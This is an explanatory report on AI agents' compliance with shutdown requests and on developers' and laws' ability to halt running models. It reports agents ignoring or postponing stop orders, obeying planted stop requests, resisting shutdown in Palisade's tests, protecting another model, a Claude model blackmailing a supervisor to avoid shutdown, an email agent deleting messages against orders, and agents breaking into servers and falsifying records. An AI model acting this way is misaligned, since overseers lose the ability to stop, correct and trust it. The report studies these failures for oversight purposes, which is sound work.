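The differences between models were larger. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with downloadable weights, failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench but 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, where its rate for the outage request was 27%. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to comply in 3.6% of tests on SWE-bench and 8.5% on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below about 0.3% on all three sets. At least for some models, then, a good result on one kind of task is weak evidence that the model will comply on another.

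These rates leave out blank or garbled replies, which Biyani and colleagues counted as neither stopping nor resisting. On Terminal-Bench, the models registered a stop in only 90.3% of tests. Fable 5 gave no non-compliant responses there, but it registered no decision in 6.1% of its tests. An operator waiting for an agent to end its own work would have to treat a missing decision as a failure too.

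### What the models did instead of stopping

In most non-compliant responses on the two benchmarks, the model issued its next command without explicitly refusing to stop. Explicit refusals and postponements made up 17% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench, so a monitor that detected only these would miss most of the failures.

A separate AI model sorted the explanations in the responses. On SWE-bench, about half of the responses contained no explanation. On Terminal-Bench, the most common explanation (39%) was that the request looked suspicious. Most of these responses came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check in these cases. In other responses, the model put the task first or said it was nearly done. Kimi K3 treated the budget warning, which was an order to stop, as a reason to hurry. It wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of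 budget". These explanations may not be the real causes of the behaviour.

Some models carried on even after the check had confirmed the request. On SWE-chat, models verified the request in 74% of all tests, and 61% of the non-compliant responses came after a successful check. This implies a failure rate of about 1.1% after verification and 2.0% without it. The models chose when to check, so the difference doesn't show that checking made them more compliant.

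The choice of commands may have been part of the problem. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses that the other model sorted, the agent said it accepted the order and asked for no delay, but then used the postpone command. That looks more like a mistake than resistance, but software that acted on the command would have left the agent running. Removing the option to postpone would prevent this error.

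### Genuine requests and planted ones

An agent that obeys every request to stop is easy for an outsider to disable, but one that distrusts such requests may ignore its own operator. Biyani and colleagues also ran tests on the two benchmarks without the signature check, to see how much it helped. They then planted unauthorised requests to stop in files and query results that an agent would read during its work, and in those tests they counted stopping as a failure.

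Fable 5's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% with the check to 23.0% without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always obeyed genuine requests, also obeyed 26 of the 32 planted ones. Biyani and colleagues counted blank replies as failures only in the runs without the check, so the comparison between the two sets of runs needs some correction. The two middle columns of this table use the same measure for both.

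| Model, on Terminal-Bench | Non-compliant, with check | No stop registered, with check | No stop registered, without check | Planted requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
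| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

On the same measure, Fable 5 rose from 6.1% to 23.0%. DeepSeek did much better without the check, perhaps because it handled the extra instructions poorly.

Biyani and colleagues conclude that, without a way to check a request's source, agents trade off ignoring genuine requests against obeying planted ones. Their figures suggest that this trade-off is milder for some models. All the planted requests used the wording of the overseer's emergency halt. Without the check, Fable 5 stopped in 96% of tests when the halt was genuine, but for only one of the 32 planted copies. Kimi and DeepSeek obeyed every genuine copy and five planted ones. So these three models could mostly tell where a message had come from without a signature. About half of Fable's failures without the check came from a different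 request, the budget warning, which it failed to obey in 70% of tests.

Judging from the planted requests, Gemini might obey a stop signal like those Lee and colleagues placed in web pages, but Fable probably wouldn't.

A signature helps only if it is checked. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped in 99.7% of the Terminal-Bench tests that let it check the signature, but it did so in only 7% of them, so it might well have obeyed a forged request too. Biyani and colleagues planted requests only in the runs without the check, so their study doesn't show how much protection the check gives. It would be safer for the harness to verify the signature and end the process without waiting for the model to decide.

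### Palisade's maths problems

An earlier experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, produced much higher rates of resistance. According to Thorstad, Palisade gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

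Those models had a task to finish and no instruction to allow shutdown. When Palisade added that instruction to the user's prompt, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when Palisade clarified that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. The rate fell to 2% only after Palisade wrote that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

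A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. The team argued that the original instructions had been ambiguous, so the earlier results were poor evidence of a drive for self-preservation. Resistance also stayed at zero when the models learned that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which is when one would most expect models that valued their own survival to resist.

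In a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, a participant repeated both results on a smaller scale. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. Palisade had reported 23.4% for the same condition, which is not far off for a sample of this size. With DeepMind's clearer wording, the model never resisted in another 100 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

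Palisade's title, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, also points to the unfinished task, so the evidence favours task completion over a survival drive as the explanation. ShutdownMod's results fit this too. In its main tests, models were most compliant when the request said that somebody had cancelled the task, which left less reason to continue.

But task completion is also the motive for resisting shutdown in the theory. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't fear death, and companies constantly give their agents tasks.

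Thorstad urges caution for other reasons. Palisade studied a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and after the instruction to comply was added, most of the remaining resistance came from one model. He is right that this is far from showing that a system would resist while causing a catastrophe. But the sensitivity to wording is a problem for everyday operation. Somebody trying to halt an agent in an emergency will probably type a few words without explaining which instruction takes priority. A developer can put that explanation in the system prompt (the standing instructions) beforehand, but according to BlueDot's write-up, Palisade found more resistance when the instruction to comply was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's prompt.

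### Shutting down another model

A model may also have to help stop a different AI system. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that all seven disobeyed their instructions in order to preserve the other model. Rogelberg gives no rates, so each model may have done this in most runs or only in a few.

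The researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing human patterns of protecting others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. They warn that AI systems could become reluctant to recommend shutdowns or report failures. That could affect OpenAI and Anthropic, which already use models to monitor other models. The effect may not carry over to a monitor that only blocks a single command, since this doesn't shut anything down. A company could test this by giving its monitor the same transcripts twice, saying once that an alert would go to a reviewer and once that it would shut down the agent.

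### An inbox in February

Few public reports describe a real agent carrying on after people told it to stop. The best-known of these cases is from February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email and told it to ask before acting. It began deleting messages without asking. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she repeatedly ordered it to stop, but it continued until she ended it at the Mac mini it was running on.

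In *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, Ahmed (2026) quotes Yue as saying she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". It is unclear how many emails the agent deleted, if any. According to the database, it "attempted" to delete emails, but according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), it deleted hundreds.

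Yue said that compaction, which shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limit, had removed her instruction to ask first. She had tried the agent on a small test inbox before using it on her much larger real one, which she called a "rookie mistake". An instruction that exists only in the conversation can disappear as the conversation grows, so a rule that must always hold belongs in the harness, which could block any deletion the user hadn't approved.

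The reason the later orders failed is less clear, and none of the three accounts settles it. The model may have read the orders and continued, or the harness may have held them back until the model finished what it was doing, leaving it no chance to obey. The result was the same for Yue, but a developer would need to know which happened, since training the model to comply wouldn't fix a harness that delivers messages late.

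ShutdownMod would probably have missed this failure because Biyani and colleagues left out SWE-chat sessions with compacted histories and inserted each request directly into the model's next input. Perez's incident count doesn't include it, because he used the database's May edition and the editors created this entry in June.

Rogelberg also reports a broader count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Among 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026, it found 698 cases (0.4%) in which a system acted against the user's intentions or behaved deceptively or covertly. At most some of these cases would involve ignored stop orders.

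### What a low refusal rate can show

A low rate in ShutdownMod is good evidence that a model usually agrees to stop during ordinary programming work, when the request reaches it and it has no hidden goal. It is also a reason to try a request first, since an agent that agrees may be able to wind down safely.

The tests replay recordings and block the commands that models issue. There was no running process to end, so the results don't show that anything would have stopped. Even an agent that fully complied could leave an export running on someone else's server.

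The tests also begin when the shutdown request arrives, so they miss any attempt to prevent it. Thorstad describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A model that prevented a shutdown request this way would get a perfect score in ShutdownMod. Anthropic said in August 2025 that it hadn't seen such behaviour in real use.

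Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. With the stop request included, the average was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. For SWE-chat it was 0.79, close to the 0.81 the same judges gave to transcripts of real use. Before the request appeared, the SWE-chat average was only 0.43, so the request and the response to it seem to have made the session look much more like a test.

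If models comply more readily when they suspect a test, the benchmarks overstate how often they would comply in real use. The results don't clearly show this effect, because SWE-chat, the set least recognisable as a test, had a rate between those of the two benchmarks. But the three sets differ in their tasks and scoring, and the judges' estimates don't show what the tested models noticed. Suspicion could also make a model less careful. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems after repeatedly reasoning that the internet it was using was a simulation.

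Fable 5 had no non-compliant responses in nearly 3,000 SWE-chat tests, but these tests came from only 50 sessions. If the sessions are a fair sample, up to about 6% of such sessions could still produce a non-compliant response under the same tests.

A small rate of ignoring requests to stop also matters more when there are many agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's highest rate was 0.33%. About 1,200 agents used the main message board during OpenAI's July incident. If each of that many agents had a 0.33% chance of ignoring a request, about four would carry on, and the chance of all of them stopping would be only 2%. Agents that share a model and read each other's messages wouldn't fail independently, so the real number could be zero or several hundred. Repeating the request might stop some of the remaining agents, but ShutdownMod tests only one request at a time. The operator would still need a way to find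 the agents that kept running and shut them down without their agreement.

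## What have developers promised, and what have they demonstrated?

An operator that can't rely on its agents to stop when told needs another way to stop them. Outsiders can judge whether a developer has one only from what it publishes, which ranges from a single sentence mentioning the danger to the record of a real emergency.

### Six strengths of evidence

This scale runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

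| Evidence | What the developer can show | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Considered risk | A document naming loss of control as a danger | Nobody may have planned a response |
| Written procedure | Instructions on who halts what, and when | Staff may not follow them, or the tools may not work |
| Tested component | A record that one part works, such as a monitor | Another part may fail, or the handover between parts |
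| Exercised path | A drill that runs from a warning to a confirmed halt | Staff knew it was coming, and the developer marked its own work |
| Witnessed surprise exercise | A drill at a time staff didn't expect, with an outsider watching | Nothing was really at stake |
| Real stop | An emergency that the developer ended before serious harm | The next emergency may be different |

A document that only names the risk of losing control of a model doesn't show whether the developer can quickly halt every copy, or has ever tried. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with European AI law, describes the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". xAI (2026) repeats those words in its safety framework and credits the code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses nearly the same wording.

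A written procedure is stronger because somebody has had to decide who acts and on what. But a documented safeguard can still fail to run everywhere it should. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to prevent Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A simple test on a contractor's account would have revealed the gap during those eleven months. Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report in August 2026.

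Testing the whole shutdown path can find failures that tests of its parts miss. On 27 June, OpenAI's alarm went off and its staff traced the source correctly, but the run continued because of the decision that followed. Separate tests of the alarm and the tracing would have passed.

A surprise exercise shows how the shutdown path works when nobody has prepared for it. All three of OpenAI's alerts came at a weekend, and staff would probably have responded faster to a drill they expected on a Tuesday afternoon. An outsider should time the exercise because a developer that times its own drill can choose when to start the clock and what counts as stopped.

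In a real emergency, staff also have to accept real losses, and the agents may do things that no exercise script includes. But a single success may be luck, as it probably was when one of Anthropic's models backed away from a real company, so several surprise exercises could be better evidence than one emergency that ended well. All of this evidence also becomes outdated as systems change. OpenAI rebuilt its package store overnight in July, and a test of the old store would have revealed little about the new one.

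### What the frameworks say about a running model

Perez compared the voluntary safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Microsoft's more general standard for responsible AI. He concluded that none of the four treats the ability to interrupt a system as a design commitment or provides for halting a model that is already running. The three safety frameworks mostly govern earlier decisions about whether to keep developing a model and whether to release it.

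Google DeepMind's framework, in the April 2026 version that Perez examined, covers the possibility that its safeguards will be circumvented or switched off. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company withholds the model from release. The framework has no provision for a model found to be dangerous after release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, found no information on how DeepMind reports serious incidents.

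OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. According to Perez, it promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest danger level, Critical, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued.

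This may be consistent with the promise, since OpenAI had not concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, and the stricter controls may have been the safeguards it had in mind. But its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has, out of caution, treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. A reader of both documents could reasonably have expected a fuller halt.

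Microsoft's 2022 standard comes closest to requiring developers to say how long stopping a system would take. They must describe their plan for rolling a system back and for turning features off, including how long each takes to reach all endpoints (the places where the system runs). Perez points out that the standard assumes these abilities exist but doesn't require anyone to build them.

Perez's conclusion holds for the four companies he compared, but it is too broad as a claim about frontier developers in general. He didn't include xAI or Meta, and xAI's framework of 30 June 2026 does mention halting a running system. If xAI determines that letting a system run would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk, it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" until it has a more targeted response. It may also cut off the accounts of users involved in an incident. Both steps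 are optional. The framework assigns "risk owners" to watch for critical incidents, but the shutdown provision doesn't specify who decides on a shutdown or how quickly it must take effect. This written procedure is weak, but it is more than Perez found at the four companies.

Perez's finding also depends on which documents he compared. Developers often describe their response to incidents in separate documents that they write to comply with the law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic's plan covers how it would respond to a safety incident, but Perez used a different Anthropic document. He also used OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rather than its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on incidents. That section refers to an internal plan for how staff judge an incident's severity and whom they notify.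 Response teams then investigate and, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents". The section gives no method of halting a model and no time limit, so including it would have changed Perez's finding only slightly.

| Document | What it provides | Evidence that the developer can stop a running model |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework, as described by Perez | Withholding a model from release | Considered risk |
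| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Halting further development | Considered risk |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) | Delaying development and deployment in some situations | Considered risk |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Containing incidents "if necessary" | Written procedure, in general terms |
| Microsoft's standard, as described by Perez | A described rollback plan, with the time it takes | Written procedure |
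| xAI's framework | A temporary full shutdown, at the company's discretion | Written procedure |

None of these provisions comes with a reported test. That matters because OpenAI staff let the June run continue despite the procedures the company had already described. By November 2025, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it had escalation thresholds, response leads, on-call rotations and a protocol specifically for AI safety incidents. It published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) on 28 May, a month before the first of the three alerts.

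### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once had a stronger commitment than the one in the table. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

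Anthropic's reason is that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. Both concern models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case for its safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched their standard. It promises no delay if its competitors are equally advanced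 but careless about safety. In situations other than the two listed, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gives his personal view that some people will be upset that the company has moved away from hard commitments. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar promises. The original commitment to pause was therefore less binding than it appeared, and the same is true of any promise that a company can change on its own.

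The argument about competition is much stronger for a long pause than for an emergency stop. A developer that halts a dangerous test for an evening loses very little ground to its rivals, and a rival's carelessness does not justify letting its own agent keep attacking a stranger's server. Anthropic could keep its reasoning about competitors and still promise to halt a running agent in an emergency, but Perez found no such promise in the policy.

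The policy's decision process would also be too slow for an emergency. It centres on a risk report every three to six months, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve. The board and a separate trust must also approve the report if the case for continuing depends heavily on risks that other companies are already imposing. This process is sensible for deciding whether to keep developing a model, but an agent with a stolen password can do a great deal of harm before the approvers meet.

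In practice, Anthropic has halted more work than its policy requires. In February it threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including broken tasks. After the incidents it disclosed in July, it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Perez notes that the company revealed the February and April measures only at the end of August.

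These pauses are good evidence that Anthropic will accept delays for safety. They are weaker evidence of how it would handle an emergency, because Anthropic does not report how long any pause took from first warning to halt, and its staff had days to decide.

### OpenAI's two half-hours

OpenAI made more specific promises after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Under the plan in its August technical report, monitors examine agents' reasoning and actions and notify security and research staff when they find something worrying. OpenAI aims to send that notification within 30 minutes after the activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as one about a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiments. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

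Two of the tools for this are still in development. One would let responders find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. The other would end an evaluation automatically if the people paged didn't respond within "a short period of time", which OpenAI doesn't define.

| Interval | What OpenAI has stated |
|---|---|
| From the dangerous act until it surfaces | No time |
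| From then until staff receive a notification | A goal of 30 minutes |
| From a page until the decision to pause | 30 minutes, unless staff establish a false alarm |
| From the decision until every run has ended | No time |
| From then until somebody confirms it | No time |

If staff meet both half-hour limits, they reach a decision within an hour of the activity surfacing. The total time to a stop would also include the last two rows. One half-hour is a goal and the other an expectation, and OpenAI hasn't published how often its staff meet them. The first row could also add hours before the first half-hour begins if any of the new monitors read sessions only after they end, as OpenAI's monitor for coding agents did in March.

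The alert of 19 July, which fired at 12:03, shows what the missing intervals could mean. If staff had used both half-hours in full, they would have decided to pause by 13:03, leaving an hour and 40 minutes to end the runs before the agents' first recorded escalation at 14:43. In fact, staff only began stopping the runs at 17:37, almost three hours after that escalation. Whether an hour and 40 minutes would have been enough depends on how fast the halt spreads, and in July OpenAI took ten days to reach the last known checkpoint.

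The rule also depends on decisions that OpenAI has not yet made. It is still developing the framework that defines which behaviour counts as severe, and it says it will clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Until then, a responder can end the experiment but may not be clearly required to.

The exception for false alarms could be another weak point. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, even though they had more than half an hour to assess them. As a result, those environments stayed in use too long. OpenAI does require a conclusive finding, which should help if staff take that requirement seriously.

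Some parts of these new arrangements have been tested as components, including OpenAI's current monitor and the monitors Anthropic uses to block escape attempts, but each company tested its own on incidents it had already studied. Anthropic's September assessment acknowledges that its pre-release testing "did not warn us" of misalignment as severe as its break-ins revealed.

Anthropic also asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models to begin by letting each model try to escape the test environment, under close human supervision and without internet access. The model has instructions to stop and report if it gets out. This is a useful test of containment, but it relies on the model to stop itself. For later tests, Anthropic asks for a monitor that ends the exercise when a run goes beyond its permitted scope.

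There is better evidence that developers can cut off customers' access, because Anthropic carried out most of the shutdown steps under pressure when it withdrew Fable 5 in June. Neither company has reported a comparable halt, from warning to confirmation, for agents working inside its own network.

### What Congress asked for

On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their agents' break-ins. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Casar and his colleague Doris Matsui that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities. The company had already described its long-term goal as graded responses to misbehaviour, with fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. The Next Web dates OpenAI's letter 2 September,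 but Casar (2026), in his reply that day, dates it 31 August.

Automatic shutdown would remove the delay while people wake up, investigate and argue. It would also stop some harmless runs, perhaps many in a hacking test. An internal evaluation is still a good place to start, because the company can usually run it again. The same mechanism would be harder to justify for an agent that a hospital was using. OpenAI's letter describes a mechanism its engineers are building, so it ranks below a tested component on the scale.

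OpenAI did not send the logs that the members of Congress had requested. Instead, it pointed to its own reports, a conference presentation and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Casar called this insufficient, objecting that OpenAI had chosen the investigators and limited what they could examine.

Several of the questions he listed as unanswered bear on whether OpenAI can stop its models. He asked how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised boundary, and whether OpenAI had identified every unauthorised action in the July incident, and on what basis. He also asked about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, which he said no OpenAI document had described, confirmed or denied. If those reports are true, OpenAI would have lost monitoring, the first step in its shutdown path, during those tests, whatever its written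 procedures required.

METR reported that OpenAI paused some evaluations after the 5 July alert, although they resumed two days later. Casar's letter is therefore slightly unfair in saying that the company let evaluations continue after both that alert and the one in June.

OpenAI has not published when the last agent stopped, and the logs could help establish that. Releasing them in full would be risky, because they probably contain working attack methods and other people's passwords. But a list of when each run received its stop order and when it ended would not have to include either.

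Rep. Greg Casar also complained to Anthropic about missing logs. In a letter published by his office, he noted that the company had dated its earliest incident to April 2026 and said it went undetected for about three months. Anthropic's later account includes an incident from January, so its answer to Congress was incomplete, apparently because the company had overlooked that case. Casar asked both companies for full responses by 15 September.

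### What developers could disclose

Under its policy, Anthropic may remove material from its public risk reports, mainly to meet legal obligations or to protect trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to explain it briefly. It gives the complete reports to at least 200 employees.

Public safety is a good reason to keep parts of a shutdown path secret. An attacker who knew which account could halt every agent could try to steal it. Developers also train models on large amounts of text from the internet, so a detailed public description of a monitor could teach a later model how to avoid it. Anthropic took a related precaution when it adapted its escape classifier for use in training. It modified the classifier so that the model would have no incentive to learn to evade it.

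These reasons justify hiding commands, credentials and the exact signs a monitor looks for, but not whether an exercise has taken place. A developer could publish the date of its last exercise, how many agents were running, what share of them stopped, how long the last agent took to stop and how it confirmed that they had stopped. It could also say whether staff had advance notice and whether an outsider watched. Bad results would embarrass the company and perhaps help somebody suing it, but that is different from endangering the public.

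The exact stop time is harder to publish safely, because an agent that knew its developer needed 40 minutes to halt it could try to finish its task in 30. A developer could instead publish an upper limit, such as two hours, and let an outside reviewer confirm that the measured time was below it.

Anthropic already has an external review process that could be used to confirm a stop time. Its reviewers receive risk reports with few or no redactions and publish their opinion of them, including whether the redactions were reasonable. They must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's policy requires this review only when a report both covers a model above the high capability threshold and omits important information, or when the company's trust requests one. Because the reviewers judge a written report, they would need access to a shutdown exercise to confirm a stop time. A separate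 outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but the policy has no procedure for halting a running model.

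## Does the law require reports or working stops?

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because no one else had to agree. A developer can't rewrite a law, but the laws that cover the most capable AI models mostly require developers to report incidents. Few require anyone to be able to stop a running system, and the most detailed American bill on the subject would not require a developer to test its shutdown method before an emergency.

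### How quickly developers must report

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has applied to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. The current version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the voluntary Code of Practice specifies how many days they have.

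| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | New York State |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 if someone has died; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market-surveillance authority |
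| EU Code of Practice | 15 days; 10 if someone has died; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office |

All these periods begin only when the developer knows about the incident, and not every dangerous event counts as an incident. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk", even if no one is harmed. Perez notes that the RAISE Act uses the same wording, and that both laws exclude deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

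It is unclear whether OpenAI's July break-in would qualify. There are no reports that it injured anyone, so only the fourth kind could apply. Some of the agents falsified records of their commands, but they did so during an evaluation that OpenAI had designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, so a lawyer could argue either side.

Even if the break-in qualified under every rule that sets a deadline for such a breach, a report would have come too late to interrupt the attack. The agents' last recorded action on Hugging Face's servers was on 13 July, and OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, so even an immediate report would have been a week late. Counting from 20 July, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the Code's five-day deadline on 25 July, and a 15-day deadline on 4 August.

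If the clock had started at the first alert, on 27 June, a report within 72 hours would have arrived about 11 days before the first leak of Hugging Face's data. But a port sweep inside a company's own network probably isn't an incident under any of these rules, and a regulator that heard about it could not have ended the run. Perez finds no authority in SB 53 or the RAISE Act to interrupt a model during or after a reported incident. A developer meets its duty to report even if it files on the fifteenth day and leaves the model running throughout.

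Reports can still lead to stops at other companies, as OpenAI's first account did at Anthropic. That account was public, but SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, so a confidential filing would have helped Anthropic only if the state had passed the warning on.

SB 53 could also enforce a stop indirectly. It requires large developers to publish how they will respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can seek a fine if a developer doesn't follow its own published framework. If a framework promised to halt any escaped agent within an hour, the state could enforce that promise, which also gives developers a reason not to make it.

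### The EU's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act is probably the best-known legal requirement for an AI stop. The provider (the company that supplies a high-risk system) must build it so that a human overseer can bring it to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Under Article 26(5), the deployer (the organisation using the system) must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Article 20 requires the provider to correct a system that breaks the Act's rules, which can mean disabling, withdrawing or recalling it.

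None of these three duties applies yet, because all three are in Chapter III of the Act, most of which the EU postponed in July 2026. The law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, some high-risk rules will not apply until 2028. Article 73's reporting deadlines may also have little effect until the postponed rules apply, because Chapter III defines which systems are high-risk.

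The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone high-risk uses. Programming isn't one, so even after 2027 a company could sell an ordinary programming agent in the EU without a stop button.

The duties will also leave gaps once they apply. The Act doesn't define a safe state. For an AI system that controls pumps in a water network, it could mean switching every pump off, leaving them all at their current settings or handing them to a human operator, and the wrong choice could cut off a town's water. Perez also points out that the Act sets the order in which the companies and authorities must inform one another, but not the order in which they must act. None of them has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

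The duty to act can move to a company less able to carry it out. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, legally becomes its provider. The original developer may still run the underlying model. It must give the new provider information and reasonable technical access, but Perez interprets those duties as supporting the checks required before a system goes on sale.

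The Act treats general-purpose models separately. Since August 2026, Article 93 has allowed the European Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the only binding provision Perez found that applies to the general-purpose model itself.

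Article 93 concerns a model's availability on the market, so it suits a case like Fable 5 better than one like OpenAI's, which involved a research model that was never released. The Code of Practice also commits developers to withdrawing a model if its risks are unacceptable, but developers decide for themselves whether they are.

### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and company policies. He found binding stopping requirements in seven.

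| Instrument | Who can or must act | What stops | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployers, providers and their overseers; authorities for market access | A high-risk system, or a model's availability | A risk or a breach of the rules |
| Vietnam's AI law | Developers, providers and state agencies | The running system | A serious incident |
| Korea's informatization act | The head of any central government agency can order it | The running system | Imminent harm to life or body |
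| Korea's AI act | The science minister can order it | The violation, which may mean ending a service | A breach of safety duties, after an investigation |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Providers and regulators | Illegal content, or the service | Illegal content, or a refusal to correct it |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | Providers and regulators | The service | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct a problem |
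| California's AI Transparency Act | The company that licenses out the system | One customer's licence | The customer has removed the system's ability to label its output |

The figure of seven in forty somewhat understates what the law requires. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws about companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately although they address the same problem. Another nine are technical standards or companies' voluntary commitments, which one wouldn't expect to be binding. Without those 22, the count is seven out of 18.

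But several of the seven would not help stop a runaway agent. The Californian law, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours over a missing label, but the system keeps running for every other customer. Only the first three instruments in the table target a running system, and the EU's version hasn't taken effect.

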